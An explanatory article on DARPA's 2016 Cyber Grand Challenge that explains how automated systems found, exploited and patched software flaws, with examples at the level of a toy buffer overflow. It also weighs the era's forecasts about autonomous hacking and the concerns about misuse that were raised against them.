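# Predictions of autonomous hacking after DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, and what happened

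## How machines find, exploit and patch software flaws

The Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC) was a contest for computer systems that find, exploit and patch flaws in software without human help. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced it in 2013 and staged the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Seven systems attacked one another's programs and defended their own. Mike Walker, the programme manager, called the contest the beginning of a revolution in software security (DARPA, *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge*, 2016).

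DARPA called such an entrant a cyber reasoning system, meaning a program that finds software flaws, proves they exist and repairs them without human direction. These are separate jobs, and a system can be good at one and poor at another.

### One flaw in a small program

Suppose a program on a server greets visitors. It asks for a name, copies the name into a box in memory with room for 16 characters, and prints "Hello" and the name. The programmer forgot to make it check the name's length. Short names cause no trouble, but if a visitor types 40 characters, the first 16 fill the box and the other 24 spill into the memory beside it. In a program written in C, that memory often includes the return address, which is the location of the instruction the processor runs after the copying is done. The extra characters overwrite this address, so the processor jumps to a meaningless location and the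 program crashes.

Programmers call the box a buffer and the accident a buffer overflow. The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a software flaw that an attacker can use to make a program do what it should not. A visitor who leans on the keyboard only crashes the greeting program. An attacker picks the letters with care, so that the ones landing on the return address spell out the location of instructions that suit the attacker, and the server then runs those instructions. An input like that is an *exploit*. (Current operating systems shuffle memory addresses and take other precautions, so a real exploit usually needs more steps.)

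A *patch* is a change to a program that removes a vulnerability. Here, a single line that cuts every name off at 16 characters would be enough. Deleting the greeting would also stop the attack, but the program would no longer do its job. Much of the difficulty of automatic repair is telling these two kinds of fix apart.

Crashing a program is much easier than taking control of it. In the CGC, systems had to produce a *proof of vulnerability*, an input that shows a flaw is real. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), a crash of the right type was enough in the 2015 qualifier. In the final, a system had to either make the rival's program jump to an agreed address and set a second agreed value inside the processor, or read a secret from the program's memory.

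A *zero-day* is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) explains that the name refers to the number of days the software's maker has known about the problem. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) describes the life of such a flaw. A programmer introduces it, attackers may find and use it, the maker learns of it, the public learns of it, and a patch comes out. The danger lasts until users install the patch, which can be long after it is written.

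### Source code and binaries

Programmers write *source code*, text in a language such as C. In the greeting program's source, the box might be named "visitor_name" and have a stated size of 16. A program called a compiler translates the source into a *binary*, the string of machine instructions that the processor runs. Names and comments are usually lost in translation. In the binary, the box is a stretch of memory that certain instructions write to, often with nothing to mark where it ends, so anyone looking for the overflow there must first work out that there was a box.

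The systems of 2015 and 2016 had only binaries to work from. DARPA had the test programs written in the C family of languages and compiled for ordinary Intel processors, but made them incompatible with every known operating system. The programs also communicated in formats that existed nowhere else, so a system could not use information about familiar software that its builders had stored in advance. The flaws were traditional ones. DARPA gave teams a list of 39 representative types, nearly all of them mistakes in handling memory, with "Classic Buffer Overflow" at the top.

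### Guessing and solving

Machines in that period searched for flaws mainly with two techniques. One was *fuzzing*, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. It works well on the greeting program because almost any long name will crash it, and a fuzzer can try thousands of names without information about the program's purpose. Better fuzzers save each input that reaches a new part of the program and generate variations of it.

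A check earlier in the program can keep a fuzzer from reaching the flaw. For example, the program might ask for a positive number before asking for a name, and continue only if the number's square is 152,399,025. This check comes from a toy program in the slides for *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016), and the only answer is 12,345. A fuzzer that picks at random from the first billion whole numbers has a one-in-a-billion chance of passing on each try, and until it passes, it can't reach the request for a name, where the flaw is. Real software has many such checks, which may require a command word, a fixed code at the start of a file, or a version number.

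*Symbolic execution* treats a program's inputs as unknowns and solves for values that drive the program down a chosen path. Suppose a program asks a visitor for a number, *x*, then asks for a name if *x*² equals 152,399,025 and stops otherwise. The analysis follows the program to this check, where the path splits in two. To reach the request for a name, the system passes the condition *x*² = 152,399,025 to a solver, software for equations of this kind, which quickly returns 12,345.

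Symbolic execution suffers from what researchers call path explosion, because every two-way choice that depends on the input can double the number of paths. If the greeting program checked whether each letter of a name was a capital, 16 letters would produce 65,536 paths and 40 letters more than a trillion. Fuzzing avoids this problem because it runs one input at a time and doesn't list the paths.

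Fuzzing and symbolic execution have complementary strengths, and Stephens and colleagues, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, combined them in a system called Driller. They divided a program into compartments separated by checks that few inputs pass. Driller fuzzes the first compartment until it stops making progress, then uses symbolic execution to find an input that passes the check. The fuzzer uses that input to start on the next compartment.

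Driller, which combines fuzzing with symbolic execution, crashed 77 programs from the CGC qualifier. Fuzzing alone crashed 68 and symbolic execution alone crashed 16. Thirteen programs were in both groups, so the two methods run separately crashed 71. Driller's gain was real but modest, and fuzzing, which makes blind guesses at high speed, still found most of the crashes. Driller also could not get past some checks. If a program computes a long checksum of a user's first message and requires the matching checksum in the second, every change the fuzzer makes to the first message breaks the match.

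Neither technique uses any knowledge of what a program is meant to do. David Brumley, whose company ForAllSecure built the system that won the CGC, also mentored a team of human hackers as a faculty member. In *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018), he credited human hackers with an intuition for where to look and the creativity to invent new classes of attack. He credited machines with precision and brute force, but they looked only for the kinds of flaw that someone had programmed them to look for.

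A *language model*, an AI system trained on large amounts of text and code, fills part of that gap. It can identify from the greeting program's source code that nothing limits the name's length, predict that a long name will overflow the box, and write an input to test this. It can also use names and comments in the code, along with common programming habits, to look for mistakes that never cause a crash, such as a missing password check. Its predictions are often wrong, so a person or an automated system has to run the program to check them.

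### Capture the flag

Hackers had long tested these skills against each other in contests called *capture the flag*. In the attack-and-defence form, each team protects its own programs while attacking those of others. Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016), the group that ran the contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas, wrote that teams receive vulnerable software, field patched versions, and launch exploits at their rivals.

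If the greeting program were in such a contest, every team would run a copy of it on a machine that the others could reach. A team that found the overflow would try to patch its own copy and exploit the other teams' copies before they did the same. Its patched copy would still have to greet visitors, because the organisers check that each program works. The format therefore tests finding, exploiting and repairing flaws together, under time pressure and against opponents who respond.

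Experts had been playing such games for more than twenty years when DARPA arranged to hold its own final alongside DEF CON (DARPA, 2014). DARPA's contest used the same kind of game, but machines played it without human help.

### The case for automation

In 2014, defending software was skilled manual work. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014), analysts often needed weeks or months for a single problem. People had to understand a flaw before they could create a virus signature, intrusion alarm or patch for it. An attacker needed only one unfixed flaw, and the amount of software was growing much faster than the number of analysts.

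DARPA supported the argument by citing analysts' estimate that such flaws went ten months on average before anyone discovered and patched them. It also cited Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL library that many websites use to encrypt traffic. Heartbleed went undiscovered for nearly two and a half years, until spring 2014, and exposed an estimated half a million secure servers. Like the greeting program, OpenSSL failed to check a length, but it read past the end of a box instead of writing past it, and sent the contents to whoever had asked.

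DARPA named no source for the ten-month figure, but it is almost certainly the 312 days that Bilge and Dumitras had reported in 2013. They searched records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security products for malicious files that had circulated before the public knew of the flaws they exploited. They found 18 such flaws from 2008 to 2011. Attacks on them had gone on for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days.

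The number is based on a few flaws that criminals or spies were already using, almost all of them in Windows or software for it, so it is a poor guide to ordinary flaws that nobody has noticed. It may also be too low, since the records began in 2008 and some attacks could have started earlier. A later study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, gave a far longer estimate. It covered more than 200 zero-days and found an average of 6.9 years between private discovery and public disclosure, according to Defense Daily's *RAND Study Finds Zero-Day Software Vulnerabilities Lifespan Almost Seven Years*. The two studies measured different things, but both support DARPA's general point that secret flaws last a long time.

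In the Symantec data, the volume of attacks on a flaw rose by as much as 100,000 times after the flaw became public. Finding flaws faster therefore helps defenders only if the patch reaches users before attackers do, which is why DARPA wanted machines that could patch flaws as well as find them.

Before the contest, there was evidence that machines could search for flaws cheaply. Brumley and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had run an early version of Mayhem, the eventual CGC winner, on 37,391 programs from Debian, a free operating system. They found 13,875 new bugs, at a cost of 28 cents each, and 250 exploits that would give an attacker a command line, at $21 each. Brumley compared these costs with the $145,000 that a hacker known as Loki had earned in 2016 for three working exploits.

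The comparison overstates Mayhem's ability, because Loki had broken into the newest versions of Chrome, Edge and Safari, which their makers spend heavily to protect, whereas Mayhem could pick the weakest programs from a whole software collection. The Debian numbers are more useful for showing how seldom a bug could be turned into a break-in, with fewer than two such exploits for every hundred bugs.

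### From the desert to Las Vegas

DARPA announced the contest on 22 October 2013, with prizes of $2 million, $1 million and $750,000 (DARPA 2013). Serious work began on 3 June 2014, when the agency released DECREE, a special operating environment for running the test programs. Teams could apply for DARPA funding or enter at their own expense.

104 teams registered and 28 reached the qualifier in June 2015. Their systems had 24 hours to deal with 131 programs, whereas human players in a typical contest got about ten programs and 48 hours (DARPA, 2015). Each of the 590 flaws that the organisers knew of was fixed by at least one system. Seven teams advanced to the final, from universities, a large defence contractor, a start-up and the capture-the-flag circuit, and each received $750,000 to prepare for it.

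DARPA had used the same method before, with cars. On 13 March 2004 it sent 15 driverless vehicles into the desert near Barstow, California, and offered $1 million to the first to complete a 142-mile course. None did, and the best covered 7.5 miles. In October 2005 the agency held a second contest over 132 miles. Five vehicles finished, led by Stanford University's "Stanley" in just under seven hours. In 2007, six of 11 teams completed a third contest, held in a mock city with traffic.

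From the start, Walker compared the contest to DARPA's earlier races for driverless vehicles, which he called the dawn of the self-driving car. DARPA's original description of the programme, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, likened the first automated defenders to the vehicles of 2004, which had not been ready for the highway. The agency did not expect the 2016 systems to compete with expert analysts or protect working networks.

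The races are good evidence that a prize can bring fast progress on the task the organisers set, but weaker evidence about how soon a technology comes into general use. Ten years after the first race, DARPA (2014) listed military trucks and other vehicles in development, but admitted that the contests' effect on this work was hard to measure.

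## What was predicted, by whom, and how firmly

The comparison with the driverless-car races showed what DARPA hoped for but not when it expected it. Most forecasts from 2014 to 2018 also gave no date. Many came from Mike Walker, the programme manager. The forecasts include five claims that can be checked against later events: a machine would win the top human hacking contest; machines would find and patch flaws in ordinary networks within seconds; attackers would lose their advantage; attacks would unfold in minutes or seconds; and hackers would be out of work.

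### A machine wins the top hacking contest

On 9 December 2014 Mike Walker told a Bloomberg event in Washington that "the world series of hacking will soon be won by a machine". He meant capture the flag, whose best-known contest takes place at DEF CON. He said that automation had traditionally lost to human attackers, but the battles were getting closer. Nextgov's *Why Even the Best Hackers Could Soon be Outsmarted by Machines* reported the speech and compared hacking with chess, where IBM's Deep Blue computer had beaten Garry Kasparov in 1997.

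Serbu (2014), who interviewed Walker for Federal News Radio that May, had already described the goal as systems so fast that the best human hackers could not defeat them. Walker added the word "soon" in his December speech.

He later weakened his prediction from a machine winning soon to one competing eventually. In July 2016 he hoped that DARPA would "eventually have a machine that can compete with top experts", according to MIT Technology Review's *DARPA Hopes Automation Can Create the Perfect Hacker*. The same month, in DARPA's *Top Teams’ Automated Cybersecurity Systems Preparing for Final Face-off* (2016), he said nobody yet knew whether autonomy with the reasoning that cyber defence requires "makes conceptual sense". He thought self-driving cars, by contrast, needed only technological progress.

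The final settled that doubt for him. On the evening of 4 August he said that people had now seen such reasoning for the first time. The winner, Mayhem, was next to compete against humans at DEF CON. "I don't expect Mayhem to finish well," he told DARPA (2016) the next morning. He added that anything but last place would be shocking, and Mayhem did finish last.

To fulfil the 2014 forecast, a machine has to finish first in the DEF CON final against full-strength human teams, without human help once play begins. A win by a human team using AI tools, or by a machine in an easier contest, wouldn't fulfil the forecast but would suggest that it was close to coming true.

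The hackers at DEF CON in August 2015 who discussed the question with Defense One for *Hackers to Military* were all confident that they would stay ahead of machines for years. One, who was providing technical support to the human contest and would not give his name, answered "Absolutely not" when asked whether a robot would beat the hackers. He pointed out that the CGC dealt mainly with memory errors and left out logic errors, such as a missing password check, which cause no crash. To recognise a logic error, a machine would have to work out whether the programmer had intended the behaviour, made a mistake or planted a backdoor.

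This was a fair objection to the tools of 2015, since fuzzers detected little besides crashes. But he also predicted that some challenges would "always be outside of the capabilities of machines", which was a bolder forecast than Walker's.

Commander Michael Bilzor, an instructor at the US Naval Academy, objected that DARPA had made the problem small enough for machines. Programs use system calls to ask the operating system for services, such as reading a file. DECREE, the Cyber Grand Challenge's special environment, had seven system calls, while teams in the ordinary DEF CON contest might use 200. Bilzor guessed that machines able to find and exploit flaws on any kind of computer, with any set of calls, were "at least a decade" away.

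The most optimistic person Defense One quoted had worked in a university's security operations centre and also wanted to stay anonymous. They expected a machine to beat a human in seven to ten years, reasoning that computers are well suited to collecting many flags in limited time. Walker himself had doubts that summer. He asked whether machines that could not win at Go or poker had any chance in a game that called for bluff and scepticism.

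### Repair within seconds

In his 2014 speech, Walker called automated machines the only hope of securing a world that might have 70 billion connected devices by 2020. In July 2016 he told reporters that attackers who found a new flaw in common software could typically exploit it for a year before anyone fixed it, and said "we want to bring that response down to minutes or seconds". He also wanted the systems to decide for themselves when to release a patch. Scientific American's *Robot Hackers Could Be the Future of Cybersecurity* reported the same aim.

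By August, Walker was presenting the aim as a prediction. The Department of Defense's *DARPA: Autonomous Bug-Hunting Bots Will Lead to Improved Cybersecurity* describes a speech in which he asked his audience to imagine a text message from the system that protects their business, saying that it had just learned of a flaw in the document reader and had written a patch "all on its own". He said of this scenario, "It's coming."

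That autumn, Walker told the story again at a security conference in New York and added how fast the system would work. It detects a zero-day that someone has used to break into a workstation, then writes and deploys a patch in 20 seconds. Knefel quotes him in *DARPA's Automated Bug Hunter Could Revolutionize Cybersecurity* as saying, "It may be hard to believe, but I believe it is coming." The article opens with a similar scene set in 2025, but Knefel chose that year, not Walker. In Walker's version, the message ends by asking a human to come and help.

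For this claim to come true, many ordinary organisations must routinely protect their networks with systems that find unknown flaws in their software, write working patches and install them, all within minutes and without waiting for a person. A demonstration would only repeat what the CGC had done. A tool that finds a flaw and sends a developer a draft fix would meet perhaps half of the claim.

DARPA also made less demanding predictions. Arati Prabhakar, the agency's director, spoke of systems that find and fix vulnerabilities "at machine speed". A software company could do that in-house before releasing a product. According to ExecutiveGov, the agency planned to make the contest technology operational and pass it to other parts of government, and one intended use was testing software before deployment.

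The best contemporary objection to Walker's text message had little to do with the quality of the machines. Brookings' *Cyber Grand Challenge contrasts today’s cybersecurity risks* argued that the obstacles to patching are seldom technological:

- Customers can rarely change the software they buy, so they have to wait until the vendor publishes a patch.
- Many organisations allow changes only in weekly or monthly windows.
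- Security teams avoid touching old, fragile servers whose failure could cost millions, and some networks forbid even a routine scan.

Having a machine write the patch in 20 seconds doesn't shorten any of these delays. A system can skip them only if its owners let it change their software without approval, which is a decision about trust and liability. Brumley, drawing on his experience as a chief security officer, later wrote for ForAllSecure that it is sometimes better to stay vulnerable than to install a patch that slows a program down or breaks it, because the damage from the patch is immediate and the attack may never come.

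Walker acknowledged that the prototypes were far from ready for ordinary networks. In the speech where he promised the text message, he compared them to Stanley, the car that won the 2005 race but could not drive on streets or handle traffic. He said the CGC systems used huge amounts of computing power on small example programs, that the bugs they found were less complex than those in real software, and that "a huge amount of engineering" lay ahead.

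He also told the audience, eleven years after the race, that Stanley's descendants were already driving themselves on American roads. The same interval would put comparable progress after the CGC at about 2027, though Walker drew no such conclusion.

### The attacker's advantage

DARPA's most frequent prediction, and its most softly worded, was that attackers might lose the advantage of needing only one unfixed flaw if machines could check all software cheaply. Walker wrote in *Machine vs. Machine* (August 2015) that the technology "may someday overturn" the attackers' dominance. A week before the 2016 final, DARPA wrote in *Cyber Grand Challenge Seeks Automation Revolution in Computer Security* that the technology "could someday blunt" the advantages of offence. After the final, Walker said that automation "may someday overcome" those advantages and give defenders "a chance at a fair fight".

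On 4 August he sounded firmer, telling DARPA he was "confident" that the contest would "speed the day" when attackers lost their inherent advantage. But almost any progress would do that, so the forecast could be wrong only if the contest had no effect.

Walker used the boldest wording in the DEF CON speech, asking people to imagine networks "where zero day cannot happen to anybody" and where having one "does not guarantee a hacker's success". Prabhakar more carefully hoped for a foundation of security that would let people get on with their business, but said it would not be "invulnerability".

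Nobody measures the attacker's advantage directly, but two measurements come close: how many zero-days attackers use each year, and whether patches reach users before exploits do. If Walker was right, both should move in the defenders' favour as automation spreads. The first needs careful interpretation, because a rise could mean that investigators have become better at catching attacks. A zero-day never guaranteed success, since the attacker still had to get past other protections, so the forecast is interesting only if it means that a zero-day would become much less useful to its owner.

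### Faster attacks and fewer hackers

In September 2016, DARPA's deputy director, Steven Walker (not Mike Walker, the programme manager), told an Air Force Association conference that the contest had made clear that "cyber effects won't be counted in months or days anymore". It would be "down to minutes and seconds", according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Smart People and Smart Machines*. He concluded that the Pentagon could not defend its networks "with lots and lots of people" and would have to automate. He expected fewer people to work with more capable machines, but did not believe that humans would ever leave the process entirely.

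His evidence was a game between seven systems on software that DARPA had written for them. It showed that machines could attack and respond quickly on that software, but not whether they could do so on a military network.

Steven Walker's forecast comes true if investigators document real attacks that go from break-in to harm within minutes while software makes the choices that a human attacker used to make, such as which flaw to use and where to go next. Speed alone is too weak a test. As Brookings noted, worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, had already spread through networks in the 1990s and early 2000s. Worms move fast because a person has written their exploits beforehand.

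The prediction that hackers would lose their work came from Andrew Ruef, a researcher at Trail of Bits, a security company that had entered the CGC. In spring 2015 he told Motherboard, in *The Rise of the Hackbots*, that if "you wanted to take" the view that robots were coming to steal everyone's future, the contest "is here to put hackers out of work". Motherboard also printed the second half of the sentence as a display quotation, without the condition.

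Ruef's serious view was much milder. He said that machines still needed people to tell them what to look for, and that a human would probably beat a machine at finding one bug in an extremely complicated program. Brumley went further in the same article, saying "you always are going to need that human" who thinks up a new attack and programs the computer to carry it out.

Ruef's half-joke about hackers losing their work will have come true only if automation leads employers to pay fewer people to find flaws and test defences. It doesn't count if the same people keep their jobs but now direct machines. Brookings thought it unlikely in the short to medium term that a cheap bot would replace the human teams that companies hire to attack their systems, because such work involves more than searching software for flaws and clients would want a person involved "if only for liability reasons".

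### Which forecasts carried dates

| Forecast | Who and when | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| A machine wins the top hacking contest | Mike Walker, December 2014 | "soon" |
| Hackers lose their work | Andrew Ruef, spring 2015 | none |
| People remain necessary to invent attacks | David Brumley, by spring 2015 | "always" |
| A machine beats a human at capture the flag | Unnamed observer, August 2015 | 2022 to 2025 |
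| Machines find and exploit flaws on any system | Michael Bilzor, August 2015 | 2025 at the earliest |
| Some challenges stay beyond machines | Unnamed hacker, August 2015 | "always" |
| Attackers lose their advantage | Mike Walker, 2015 and 2016 | "someday" |
| Mayhem finishes last against humans | Mike Walker, 5 August 2016 | that weekend |
| Systems write and install their own patches | Mike Walker, August and autumn 2016 | "coming" |
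| Attacks take minutes or seconds | Steven Walker, September 2016 | none |

Mike Walker's only forecast with a date was that the contest's winning machine would lose to human teams. Only two people gave a number of years. Both were bystanders at a conference, and one was anonymous. Bilzor's estimate of "at least a decade" set no upper limit, so it would be wrong only if machines managed the full task before August 2025.

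An "always" prediction is easier to refute than a "someday" prediction, because one machine that reliably finds logic errors or invents a new kind of attack would refute it, while "someday" sets no deadline.

### What the Debian scan showed

The optimists' strongest evidence was Mayhem's scan of Debian, which found bugs for 28 cents each. In 2018 Brumley cited the scan to argue that only machines could keep up with the volume of software, since developers released a new app on the Google and Apple stores every 13 seconds.

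His figures for the scan are inconsistent. He wrote that it took three years of processor time, which "amounts to five minutes per application". But 37,391 programs at five minutes each would take about 130 days, while three years would allow about 42 minutes each.

The original paper, *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting* (Avgerinos, Rebert, Brumley and colleagues, 2014), reports different numbers. The researchers tested 33,248 Debian programs and found 11,687 bugs. They used an improved form of symbolic execution that reduces the path explosion by analysing many paths together where it can. They allowed less than 15 minutes per run and put the total at 18 months of processor time. That is plausible, because they made at most about 79,000 runs, and 18 months divided among that many is ten minutes each. But their results table lists a run time of 235.6 million seconds, or about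 seven and a half years, which is more than three times what the 15-minute limit allows. It is therefore unclear from the paper how long the scan took.

The 2014 paper does explain the prices Brumley gave in 2018. The team used its own cluster of 100 virtual machines and estimated that Amazon's would have cost 28 cents per distinct crash, or about $3,270 for 11,687 crashes. The team had confirmed 152 exploits that open a command line, so each would have cost roughly $21.50, which matches Brumley's figure of $21. At 28 cents per bug, his own totals of 13,875 bugs and 250 exploits would give about $15.50 per exploit. He seems to have combined the paper's prices with the counts from a larger scan.

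These discrepancies don't change the main result, which is that a machine could find a crash for well under a dollar. But people read too much into the crashes. ForAllSecure later described the scan as covering more than 38,000 programs, called each of the 13,875 bugs a vulnerability, and counted about two million crashes as "successful hacking of programs".

Alexandre Rebert, who helped build Mayhem, had been much more cautious at the time. He wrote in *1.2k bug reports for Debian, some may be security* (2013), a message to a security specialists' mailing list, that "most of the bugs have no security implications."

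A crash matters to security only if an attacker can gain something by causing it. The greeting program in the previous section was dangerous because it ran on a server and accepted names from strangers. If it ran on a laptop and greeted only the laptop's owner, the owner could crash it by typing 40 characters, and nobody else would be affected. Rebert identified two kinds of crash that deserved attention: those in programs that run with more privileges than the person who starts them, and those in programs that open files from people the user has no reason to trust. The scan had not tested input from network connections.

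Rebert could list the first kind automatically. The second was harder, because someone had to know the program well enough to judge where its files came from. He thought the volunteers who maintain each Debian package would have to do this, which he called "an unsatisfying solution", but he saw no alternative.

Even the number of bugs is approximate, because the team counted two crashes as different bugs if the chain of functions running at the time differed. One mistake can cause crashes along several chains, and two mistakes can cause crashes along the same chain. In *Enhancing symbolic execution with veritesting*, a note on the paper, the researcher Reid called the 28-cent figure imperfect for this reason, but also one of the key numbers for anyone deciding whether to use such a tool.

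Avgerinos and colleagues had reported 1,043 crashes by the time they wrote the paper, and finding the right developers and disclosing the flaws responsibly took up most of their time. Debian's maintainers had by then fixed 162 of the bugs. *Exploiting Trade-offs in Symbolic Execution for Identifying Security Bugs* (Avgerinos, 2014) gives a count of 202 fixed bugs by August 2014, and *Technical Perspective*, a 2016 commentary on the research, gives 229, about 2% of the 11,687 bugs.

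The reports were good, but there were too many of them. Each came with an input that caused the crash, and nobody on Debian's bug tracker marked any as impossible to reproduce. If each of the 11,687 bugs took an hour, one maintainer would need nearly six years to handle them all, and most of that work would do nothing for security. The 28 cents paid only for finding the crash. Someone still had to judge the crash, find the developer, write a fix, check that it broke nothing and get users to install it.

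The same bottleneck was back on a larger scale a decade later, with security leaders warning that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*).

### The fear of misuse

On the day of the final, three staff members of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a group that defends civil liberties online, published a warning that attackers could benefit more than defenders if software flaws were easy to find but slow to fix. They were Nate Cardozo, Peter Eckersley and Jeremy Gillula, according to Nextgov's *A word of caution for DARPA's cyber challenge champ* (2016). They called the contest "very cool, very innovative" and possibly "a little dangerous".

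Their main scenario was a new version of the Morris worm, which spread across the internet in 1988. The new worm would find new zero-days on each machine it reached and use them to spread further. Someone might release it by accident. Automatic patching, the obvious defence, would fail on the many devices that can't be updated remotely or whose makers no longer supply updates. Network equipment could filter out some attacks, but only if it could read the traffic. Encryption prevents that unless the network's owner decrypts all traffic passing through, which creates other security problems.

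The EFF staff also argued that automated hacking could endanger devices that had been fairly safe because they were not worth an attacker's trouble. Breaking into an unpopular model of internet-connected thermostat might take days or weeks and gain the attacker little. With a tool that finds and exploits flaws in any software it encounters, an attacker could go after every device built around a certain type of chip.

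They did not want to stop the research, and doubted that anyone could. They asked researchers to consider how easily someone could turn a defensive tool into an offensive one, whether owners could patch the systems it targeted, and what would happen if its code leaked to a hostile state or escaped onto the internet. They recommended precautions that grew with the risk, from encrypted disks to computers with no network connection. They also proposed an "Autonomous Cybersecurity Asilomar Conference" to work out guidelines, named after the 1975 meeting at which geneticists discussed the safety of their research.

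Engadget's *Hacking and AI* (2016) treated the warning as a moral panic. It mocked the "ethics cops at the EFF" and summed up their position as "let's make rules because there are bad guys". This was unfair, because the EFF staff had rejected outside regulation and asked researchers to write their own guidelines.

Mike Walker had already answered such worries in July, in the briefing that MIT Technology Review covered. He said it was unclear whether the contest's techniques would work on real software. The EFF staff agreed, so they thought extreme precautions were probably unnecessary for the time being. Walker also noted that DARPA required the teams to publish their code. He argued that if everyone had the technology, misuse would not be feasible, "because the bugs that will be found will already have been patched".

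This second argument works only if defenders find the same bugs as attackers, find them first, and get the patches onto people's machines. Publishing the code helps with the first condition and perhaps the second, but it does nothing for a thermostat that cannot receive updates or a company that installs patches once a month. The Debian scan had also shown that few bugs get fixed even when friendly finders publish their results and write to the maintainers. On this point the EFF staff had the better argument in 2016, although they had no example of the worm they feared.

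The EFF staff considered the CGC tools harmless because they worked only on DARPA's simplified system, but asked what would happen if later rounds targeted "commonplace software". DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, targeted such software.

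## The 2016 final: machines against machines

According to DARPA's published archive, the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge ran from nine in the morning until a little after six in the evening on 4 August 2016 and lasted 96 rounds. Seven systems played on a stage in Las Vegas in front of thousands of people. Their builders sat within sight of the machines, but an air gap (the absence of any network connection) kept them from intervening if a system crashed or made a poor decision.

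Organisers and competitors both published detailed accounts. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018) explains how the organisers designed the scoring and what went wrong with it. Shellphish, a team of students and researchers from the University of California, Santa Barbara, came third and released the code of its system, Mechanical Phish. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) argues that the team had some of the best technology in the contest but some of the worst strategy. This conclusion is favourable to the team's own engineers, but the organisers' figures support much of it.

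### Seven system calls and 82 services

The programs in the contest ran on DECREE, DARPA's purpose-built operating system. Its seven system calls let a program stop, send data, receive data, wait for data, claim memory, release memory and obtain random numbers. DECREE had no files, so a program could not store anything for later.

Linux has more than 300 system calls, while DECREE, the contest's operating system, had seven. The difference matters most for symbolic execution, which needs a model of what each call does to the program. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, who were members of Shellphish, wrote in *Mechanical Phish* (2018) that DARPA had removed a great deal of tedious engineering by cutting the list. Many in the team thought DECREE was "the biggest thing that made the CGC possible".

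The systems had to defend and attack 82 small network programs, here called services, each with at least one flaw its author had planted. Up to 30 services were in play at once, and each remained in play for at least ten rounds. All seven systems started with identical copies. A system could submit an exploit to use against its rivals, a patched replacement for its own copy, or rules for filtering its network traffic. DARPA's computers launched the exploits, up to ten times a round against each rival's copy.

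Exploits took effect in the round after submission. Patches took longer because the service first went offline for a round, during which rivals could download the patched version and search it for weaknesses before it went into use. A round lasted just under six minutes on average, so a patch began to protect a service about six to twelve minutes after submission, however quickly the system had written it.

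DARPA let teams see their rivals' patches to discourage fixes that merely hid a flaw, but the teams rarely examined them. Shellphish was afraid to run its heavier analysis on other teams' binaries because they might contain code meant to crash or clog its tools, and it knew of no other team that had run such analysis. Price and colleagues found no case of a system exploiting a flaw that a rival's patch had accidentally introduced.

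### The scoring formula

For every service in every round, DARPA calculated a score by multiplying three terms:

**score = availability × security × evaluation**

- **Availability** runs from 0 to 1. It is the lower of two measures: the share of functional tests that the service passes, and its performance. The performance measure starts to fall when a replacement needs over 5% more running time, over 5% more memory or a file over 20% larger. Availability is zero in the round when a service is offline for replacement.
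- **Security** is 2 if no rival proved a vulnerability in the service during the round, and 1 if any rival did.
- **Evaluation** is 1 + *x*/6, where *x* is the number of rivals, out of six, whose copies of the service the system exploited.

The result lies between 0 and 4, and DARPA multiplied it by 100 for the scoreboard. A system's final score was the sum over all services and rounds. The organisers multiplied the terms so that a system could not win by excelling at only one of them.

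DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set*, a guide for the teams, shows how to estimate the slowdown. If a batch of tests takes 100 seconds with the original program and 112 with the replacement, the overhead is 12%. DARPA warned that availability would drop faster than linearly once overhead exceeded the 5% allowance, but kept the exact curve secret so that teams could not tune their systems to it. Price and colleagues later conceded that the secrecy had created too much ambiguity and led some teams to model the penalty incorrectly.

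Suppose the greeting program from the first section is one of the services and has 15 rounds left. If its owner leaves it unchanged and nobody attacks, it earns 2 points a round, or 30 in total. It earns one point less in each round in which a rival exploits it.

The owner has a patch that stops the attack completely but slows the program by 12%. If this reduces availability to 0.9, the patched program earns nothing in the round it is offline and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points in each of the other 14, for a total of 25.2. Patching is therefore worthwhile only if rivals would otherwise have exploited the program in at least five of the 15 rounds. A patch within the 5% allowance would earn 28 points and break even at two exploited rounds.

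If no rival ever finds the flaw, the slow patch wastes 4.8 of 30 points. This is why Brumley remarked that it can be better to stay vulnerable than to install a patch that loses points. To play well, a system had to estimate how likely an attack was, as well as write patches.

### How Mayhem found and fixed flaws

*Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, by Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, describes an early version of Mayhem that could only find and exploit bugs. For the contest, ForAllSecure had to add the ability to defend and to decide what to do without human input.

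Mayhem first translated the binary into a form that is easier to analyse, a step called lifting. One machine instruction can have several effects. For instance, an instruction that subtracts two numbers also records whether the result was zero or negative, and a later instruction may depend on that record. The lifted version lists each effect as a separate statement, so the analysis code doesn't have to handle the peculiarities of Intel's instruction set.

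To find bugs, Mayhem ran fuzzing and symbolic execution side by side and passed the results of each to the other. The team had first looked for the single best technique, but decided during the contest that this was a mistake. Mayhem also searched around every crash it found, on the theory that one bug often has others nearby.

Fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution found 33%. The 33% understates symbolic execution's contribution because each bug was counted only under the technique that produced the final crash. Symbolic execution often produced an input that passed a difficult check, and the fuzzer then used that input to find the bug behind the check.

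Mayhem had two kinds of defence. It could *harden* a binary, which means adding general protections whether or not anyone has found a flaw. One such protection, the stack canary, is a secret value next to the return address. An overlong name in the greeting program would overwrite the canary before reaching the return address, and the program would detect the change and stop before jumping there. Other protections restrict where a program can jump, shuffle its memory addresses or prevent the processor from running data as code.

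When Mayhem found a bug, it could also add a safety check to the faulty instructions. In the greeting program, the check would test the name's length. Such a fix usually slows the program less than hardening all of it, but it protects only against the bug Mayhem has found.

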